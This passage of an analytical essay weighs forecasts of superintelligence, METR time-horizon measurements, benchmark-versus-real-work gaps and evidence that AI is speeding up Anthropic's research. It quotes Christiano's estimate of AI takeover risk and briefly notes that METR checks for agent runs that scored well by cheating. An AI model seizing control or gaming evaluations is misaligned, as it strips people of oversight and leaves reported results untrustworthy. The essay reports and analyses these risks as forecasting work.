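*AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong writer ronbodkin's (2026) variant of the AI Futures model, shows how much depends on these harder kinds of judgement. It defines "transfer" as the ability to pick small-scale results that still work at large scale, and "validity" as the ability to tell whether a better test score means a more useful system. A laboratory soon learns whether it judged transfer correctly, because it can run the large version, but it may not learn whether it judged validity correctly until customers have used the system for months.

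In the AI Futures model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. On a bell curve, that takes an average researcher to roughly the best in 700. ronbodkin forecasts TED-AI in June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve at this rate, and in February 2029 if validity improves by only half a standard deviation for each year of such progress, which would take an average researcher past about two-thirds of the others. The 2027 forecast therefore depends heavily on a rate that is hard to measure, although making that rate six times slower delays TED-AI by only 20 months, because every other part of the loop keeps speeding up.

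### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. His central claim, quoted in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), is that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own decide what happens on Earth and people can't stop them. He thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He also said that no such number is based on a quantitative model or a set of past cases, so it can only express somebody's judgement.

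A takeover requires AI systems that would try to take power and could succeed, so this isn't exactly a forecast of superintelligence. Christiano came closer to one on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where he saw "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce AI systems much better than humans at almost everything (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Patel summarised this as a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government.

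Christiano's main argument starts from mathematics, where AI produced a surge of new results in October 2026. In the second lecture, he argued that this surge surpassed the progress of the previous decade. He then asked what would happen if progress in machine learning sped up in the same way, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thinks the two fields are very similar, though he grants that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power. But AI companies are also putting much more money and effort into automating machine learning.

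The comparison has some merit because both fields give a machine clear feedback. A proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it, and a new training method lowers a model's error or doesn't. But testing a training method can take weeks on thousands of chips. If AI produced a hundred times as many ideas, a laboratory could still test only as many as its chips allowed, and its progress would depend on how well AI chose which ones to test. So the surge in mathematics is a good reason to expect many more ideas about machine learning, but a weaker reason to expect a matching increase in results.

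Christiano also said that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. Eight years have passed since 2018, so at double the pace AI would make as much progress again in four. He expects a slowdown eventually but said there was "really no evidence" that it would come within four years. That is too strong, because the growing lead times for data centres and the rising cost of each improvement are both evidence that it could, though neither is conclusive.

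### What the heads of AI companies say

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and said he expected it within a few years. He meant a large number of AI systems with the ability of outstanding experts. Mowshowitz summarises the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). One of Amodei's doubts was whether models would master tasks whose results are hard to check, since AI companies train them largely on tasks with checkable results. He answered that models already apply what they learn from checkable tasks to the others. Even if that stopped, he said, they would still master everything that can be checked, including programming.

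This is an argument, because evidence could count against it. If models kept improving at programming for two years but hardly improved at negotiating, Amodei would be wrong about how well their skills carry over. His 90% applies to the whole decade, so he can be much less sure about the next two or three years.

Anthropic has predicted more specifically that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers it unlikely to come true. It also says that Anthropic should have defined the prediction more precisely and predicted some earlier milestones, so that people could check its progress.

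"Superintelligence is arriving", Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 in a post quoted by Common Dreams. He said that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. This repeats the argument that automated research leads to superintelligence, but he gave no evidence for any of its steps. He also warned about a machine "1,000 times smarter" than people in every field, though no scale exists for measuring intelligence that way. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down.

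Other statements are about the singularity, a different event, which Axios describes as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Sam Altman said in the summer of 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. The singularity in this sense could have started while superintelligence was still many years away. Axios adds that people were still choosing the research goals and checking the results.

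Company leaders have seen unreleased models and internal measurements, so their opinions carry some weight, but they also raise money from investors who hope they are right. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a leader's forecast comes from the evidence and how much from the financial incentive. Even METR's report only partly solved this problem, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

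### Doubts among those who expect it soon

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, but he doesn't accept the AI Futures Project's date. In November 2026 he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people have started to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

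One of his reasons is that past measurements are noisy, which matters a great deal when growth is exponential. For example, the middle estimate from TasteVal is that research taste doubles every three months. If an SAR needs 32 times the research taste of today's best model, which is five doublings, it would take 15 months. But Sherburn's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so the wait could be less than nine months or more than two years, even if the trend never changes.

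The case for 2027 also looks stronger than it is because so many people have raised alarms. Many of them were reacting to the same METR report. Mother Jones notes that they belong to a small world, in which Christiano, for example, is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has issued similar warnings. According to the magazine, most people even in this group think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. This fits Patel's prediction, reported in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

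## Whether test results carry over to real work

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely heavily on test scores. Most of the tests consist of tidy problems whose answers a computer can check, but work in an AI laboratory is less tidy. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared test results with records of what AI agents do inside OpenAI and Google, and concluded that the tests make the agents look more than thirty times as capable as they are. If he is right, AI systems could excel on tests for years before they could replace the people who build them.

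### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The length refers to how long a skilled person would need, so an AI system with a two-hour horizon may itself finish in minutes. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent got a good score by cheating, and fit a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

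$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The chance reaches 80% at a shorter length, $h/4^{1/b}$.

The two horizons can differ greatly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR initially measured the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Those two points imply that $b$ is about 0.58. If the curve kept the same shape for easier tasks, the model's 95% horizon would be about two minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at very high success rates because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

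Gary Marcus, whose main concern is reliability, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR replies that the 80% horizon, though shorter, has grown at a very similar rate to the 50% horizon. That has been true of METR's own tasks, but OpenAI's records of real work look different.

A horizon also averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR once estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not have helped with the kind of task it always failed.

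### Running out of hard tasks

METR's method needs tasks that the best models fail. Without enough failures, METR can't tell at what task length the success rate drops, and the horizon could be almost any large number.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
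| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), which had just enlarged its set of tasks. These figures still contain a statistical mistake that METR corrected in March. The ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 are more than three and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes a warning about this from METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

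In January 2026 METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By early March, Cotra (2026) considered the new set nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. In May, a little over three months after the expansion, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

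New tasks can also change the trend. For models released since 2023, METR measured a doubling time of 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones, though the models were mostly the same. Extending the trend for several years therefore gives quite different dates depending on which tasks METR happened to include.

Other tests have stopped being useful in much the same way. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, describes how researchers introduce a test, models soon reach top scores, and researchers write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. This is a problem for sceptics who point to a low score, because the score may soon rise. But a high score can mean less than it seems to. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most purposes.

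On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths are still doubling about every 3.6 months. So on tasks with checkable answers, growth has continued at least as fast as before.

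### Naam's comparison with real work

In September 2026 OpenAI released figures on how often its coding agents succeeded at tasks its own researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, covering only one period. OpenAI then published a longer series in November, using a revised method.

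Naam calculates from these charts that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these lengths with the horizons implied by Epoch's capability index, which combines scores on dozens of tests into one number. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five extra points on the index, so one can estimate the horizon of a model METR hasn't tested. (METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster progress relies on a similar index, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*) Naam finds that the estimated horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

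The two multiples imply different horizons, 8.8 hours (33 times 16 minutes) and about 6.2 hours (41 times nine minutes), because Naam uses a separate estimate for each company's own model. Both estimates are longer than the highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces, which is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. He is therefore comparing real work with an extrapolation from an index, not with a measured test result.

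Such extrapolations can be too high. Before METR had measured Mythos Preview, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* to predict an 80% horizon of around six hours. That is 50% longer than the four hours on Naam's chart. If the 8.8 hours for OpenAI's model is too high by the same proportion, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 22-fold, and Naam's basic point would still hold.

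A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it is smaller than it sounds if growth is exponential. If the horizon on real tasks doubles every four months, it will go from 16 minutes to 8.8 hours in about 20 months. Horizons on tests would grow by the same factor in that time, so real work would stay about 20 months behind, a modest delay to a forecast of superintelligence. If the horizon on real tasks doubled only once a year, it would take five years to reach 8.8 hours, and if it stayed flat, it would never reach that length. The speed of growth matters much more than whether the gap today is 20-fold or 40-fold.

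### What the monthly figures show

Naam says the gap is widening. By his account, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI reports that success on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

Both can be true. We can fit OpenAI's two published groups of tasks with the same kind of curve that METR uses, treating the two- to four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the four- to eight-hour tasks as 5.7.

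| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two- to four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four- to eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double and nearly eight years to close a 33-fold gap. The agents became much better at long tasks, but because their success rate now falls more gently as tasks get longer, the task length at which it drops to 80% hardly changed.

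The 80% figures here are sensitive to small changes in the success rate, because they lie far below the lengths of the tasks used to calculate them. If the October success rate on two- to four-hour tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes. The calculation gives the same 16 minutes as Naam's adjusted figure, but this is probably partly luck. His trend deserves more weight than these two points because OpenAI's charts also cover shorter tasks, but it also relies on the part of the curve where small changes in success have large effects.

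Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. The estimated speed of growth on real tasks is therefore based on one company's data over less than a year.

Which horizon matters depends on how easily somebody can check the work. Suppose an agent writes a faster version of a program and a test shows within a minute whether it gives the same answers. A 50% success rate is then good enough, since a researcher can start four agents and keep whichever result passes. The same rate is far less useful if the agent reports that a training method doesn't work and the researcher would need two days to check. To replace researchers altogether, an AI system needs to be highly reliable at work that is slow to check, or have some way to check its own results.

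### How much of the gap comes from the measurements

Part of Naam's gap probably reflects whose time the researchers count. METR describes a two-hour task as one a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would be faster, by up to ten times according to estimates Naam mentions. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced staff, a job that METR would list as two and a half hours could appear in OpenAI's figures as 15 minutes. Correcting for the full factor of ten would cut the 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings, or about seven months at METR's pace.

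Ten is the upper end, though, and OpenAI estimated these times without saying that it had timed anybody. The correction also wouldn't change the doubling time if METR's workers always took ten times as long as an insider, because every horizon on the chart would be too long by the same factor. The same reasoning limits Nathan Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. A biased group would move the whole line up or down, and would bend it only if the bias differed between short and long tasks. The bias could have differed, given how many of the long tasks have estimated times.

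Researchers also choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that changes in those choices may explain some of the improvement. Such changes could raise or lower the success rate. If agents succeed at 70% of routine three-hour jobs and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and staff delegate equal numbers of both, the success rate is 45%. If staff grow more confident and make three-quarters of the jobs unfamiliar, it drops to about 33%, though the agents are as good as before. If staff learn to delegate only the routine jobs, it rises to 70%. OpenAI's September figures show staff delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

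Many real requests are also vague. Naam's 16-minute figure allows for some of this, but the November success rates count only what agents did without help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Some interventions may have rescued an agent that had gone badly wrong. Others may have just clarified which data set the researcher meant, which a human assistant would also have needed to know. On tasks of this length, researchers may have eventually got what they wanted more than twice as often as agents succeeded alone.

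That helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents with such short horizons. Infobae reports that in an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is good evidence that the agents are useful, but weaker evidence that they could take over the research, because the researchers assumed they would still be in charge.

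### Work that is hard to score

The replies so far narrow the gap between test results and real work, but real research includes work that neither kind of figure measures well. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote. Its success rates therefore cover the work that researchers hand to agents and omit much of what researchers still do themselves.

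Success rates vary widely even within that work. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If a project needs all of these, progress will increasingly depend on the work that agents do worst. For this reason, OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

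METR has long acknowledged that its tasks are less messy than most jobs. Its researchers scored them for "messiness" on a scale up to 16, with points for things like unclear goals. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, METR found that their performance also dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of running an automatic check. For example, a program can pass every test but be so badly organised that it is hard to maintain.

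AI may score lower on messy work and still improve at it just as fast. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon starts a thousand times shorter would lag by about ten doublings, or more than three years at the pace METR measured. AI could therefore automate programming long before it can do everything a human expert does.

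The November update included more tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AI will transform society quickly, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

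How bad the first result is depends on how often the same researchers would find a colleague's proposal useful, since most first drafts of a test are probably not worth running. Still, it contrasts sharply with Sherburn's TasteVal, in which the best model matched human experts at designing experiments for problems that Sherburn had set. METR asked for something closer to the earlier step of deciding what is worth measuring. Models seem considerably weaker at this, though the evidence comes from very few tasks.

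Training may explain the difference, since companies can't reward a good choice of research direction as quickly as a correct proof. If skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement, as Dario Amodei expects, the judgement scores should start rising soon after the scores on checkable tasks.

### A measurement that could settle it

OpenAI or Google could answer most of this by drawing a random sample of a few hundred tasks from everything its researchers do, including the planning they rarely delegate. Staff who know the projects would do the tasks and record their times. The company would keep the tasks secret so that no model could be trained on them, and give the same tasks to each new model. The people who needed the work would grade it without knowing whether a person or a model had done it. Agents could ask questions, and the company would record how many they asked. An outside group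 such as METR would have to check the results, because the company has an interest in them.

This would remove the effects of selective delegation and of different human times, and measure growth on a fixed set of tasks. The two sides also predict very different results. Starting from 16 minutes, the 80% horizon would reach about two hours after a year if it doubled every four months, but about 25 minutes if it doubled every 19 months. A twofold error in either figure wouldn't hide the difference.

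## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An AI agent that fails at half of its research tasks can still make the people working with it faster. If faster research then produces better agents, those agents could speed up research further, as most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years assume. The best public evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. But progress can double in speed without starting this cycle, and how soon superintelligence might arrive depends heavily on whether the cycle occurs.

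### A model of the feedback

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

$$A' = A^{1-b} L^{c}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $A'$ is how fast it is rising, and $L$ is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $L^{c}/A^{b}$. The exponent $b$ describes how quickly discoveries get harder. If $b$ is 1, growth halves each time software becomes twice as efficient, unless the amount of labour rises. The exponent $c$ describes how much extra labour helps. If $c$ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace, perhaps because many of them would duplicate one another's work. (The earlier calculation about transistors assumed that $c$ was 1.)

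Now suppose AI does the research, and the labour it supplies rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{c-b}$, so growth speeds up if $c$ is larger than $b$, that is, if the ratio $r = c/b$ exceeds 1. The table is based on the assumptions that $b = 1$ and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
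| Second | 9.1 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 6.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 5.2 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 4.0 | 12 | 27.6 |
| All five | 37 months | 60 months | 95 months |

At $r = 1.4$, each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. The times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would take no more than about 50 months in total. This is the hyperbolic growth that Genewein and colleagues describe. At $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before. Software still becomes 32 times as efficient in eight years, but progress keeps slowing.

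The ratio $r$ determines whether growth speeds up, and the difference between $c$ and $b$ determines how sharply it does so. With $b$ at 0.5 and $c$ at 0.7, $r$ is still 1.4, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last instead of 0.76. A $c$ above 1, as in the first column, would be strange for human researchers, because twice as many people would make more than twice the progress. It is less strange for AI, since more efficient software could provide researchers that are both more numerous and more capable.

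Nobody knows $r$ for AI research with much confidence. In a July 2026 METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a fuller model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

### What computing power changes

The equation leaves out computing power, which laboratories need both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. Let $K$ be the supply of chips for experiments, and $d$ describe how much extra chips help:

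$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{L^{c} K^{d}}{A^{b}}$$

Suppose $b$ is 1, $c$ and $d$ are both 0.5, and the supply of chips doubles every year. With a fixed human staff, efficiency growth settles at about 41% a year, because $A$ rises with the square root of $K$. If AI takes over the research and its labour rises in proportion to $A$, growth climbs until efficiency doubles every year. The laboratory then makes in one year the progress that used to take two (1.41 × 1.41 is about 2), even though $r$ is only 0.5. The pace settles at this new level, and progress would slow again if the supply of chips stopped growing.

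A one-time improvement in tools would do even less. If a new assistant made every researcher twice as productive and then never improved, the pace of research would jump, then gradually fall back to where it started as the problems got harder.

Even this version probably overstates how easily labour can replace chips. In it, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but a real laboratory can test only as many ideas as its chips allow.

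On the other hand, AI can increase the supply of chips by earning money. Todd describes a loop in which revenue pays for more computing power, which leads to better models and more revenue. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. Todd points out that this acceleration reflects Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

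An industry's revenue growth can speed up even when no company's growth does. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Faster growth in the industry's revenue, or in the spending it funds, is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Reinvesting AI revenue in computing power also speeds up development more slowly than using AI to improve software, because companies have to build data centres before they can use them.

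### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and drew on about fifteen interviews and data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

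METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as in the two years before it.

News reports gave several different ranges for the result, because METR gave several figures that describe different things.

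| Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | METR's main estimate from AECI scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The estimates METR gets from those scores by analysing them in other reasonable ways |
| 1.4 times | The estimate when METR includes other developers' models |
| About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on interviews and unpublished evidence |

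The last row best summarises what METR believes. The confidence interval in the first row covers only statistical noise in one way of analysing the scores, so the real uncertainty is wider. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that even METR's team disagreed to some extent.

The estimate depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the company had earlier published a speed-up figure of 1.7 times, and that METR attributed its higher figure to the newer models it had included.

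METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but said this was very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, the same figure the AI Futures Project used in its forecasts. METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. But compute for experiments could still have grown faster than before, and Tadepalli suspects that this drove much of the acceleration.

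Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people, not by working alone. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The researchers also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of chips, data or better algorithms. They found no significant bottleneck, but they said their understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and they weren't confident in the conclusion. This finding is a reason not to predict a slowdown in the next year, but it doesn't rule one out.

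METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, for much the same reasons as in the model above. Research gets harder as it advances, and progress depends on growth in compute, so some other input would have to grow enormously to compensate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that people found the result surprising, since Anthropic had said six weeks earlier that the speed-up was 1.5 times or more.

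### Weaknesses of the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of METR's work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's conclusions harder to check, but said a full explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

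McCandlish's reason is serious, because a company that learned how to double its pace would probably do so. But withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about the most important question in its report. Even full publication might not settle that question. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together.

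The public part has a different weakness, because AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks whose results people or programs can check fairly easily. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. This matters for the feedback because if models improved twice as fast at passing tests but no faster at choosing experiments, they would add less and less to the research that produces their successors.

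Such gains can be uneven. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of ability at about the time companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, but not on a fourth, which was based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data from the test for comparison, so it could have missed a real change.

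Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, or the index may have understated it. If the index rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 28.5 points a year afterwards, the speed-up was 1.9 times. But if the true earlier pace was 20 points a year, the speed-up was only about 1.4 times, which is also the figure METR gets when it includes other developers' models. METR considers this explanation of the gap, and also considers whether other companies fit their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does. If they do, Anthropic's own scores would be the better guide.

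METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. The German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. It adds that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. The true speed-up could therefore be well above or below a factor of two, but several of the doubts would have to be right at once to justify an estimate of no acceleration.

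### What companies and their staff report

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace of progress.

The equation can help reconcile the numbers in two ways. If research labour really had risen 12-fold and AI had made progress only 1.7 times as fast, $c$ would be about 0.21, and doubling the labour again would speed up progress by only 16%. If $c$ is 0.5, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires only about 2.9 times the labour, and the employees are overestimating by a factor of about four. Both explanations could be partly true. Either way, staff feeling 12 times as fast is weak evidence that an explosion is coming,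 because extra labour adds little to progress in the first case and the poll is wrong in the second.

Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic says its typical engineer added roughly the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024, and eight times the 2024 amount in the second quarter of 2026. The rise began when Claude started to run code instead of just suggesting it, and steepened when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. For instance, an engineer might ask Claude for three versions of an experiment that used to need only one.

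METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in May 2026, in a review of the company's February report on the risks from automated research. METR (2026) said that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk because it covered too few people and gave them too few answers to choose from. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

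METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic's report concentrated on ruling out full automation of research, even though AI could speed up research substantially long before that. The November assessment supports METR on this point, since people were still doing much of the research when the pace doubled.

Experiments would be better than surveys, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) describes a study that began in August 2025, in which 57 programmers submitted tasks and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Comparing the completion times should show how much AI helps, but METR found that the spread of AI had made this harder to measure. Programmers who depend on AI for tedious jobs may not submit them to a study that might forbid it. The study would then leave out the tasks where AI helps most, and the measured benefit would be too small.

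Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

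In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

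In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR was right about the wording, because no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

### One doubling, or growth that feeds itself

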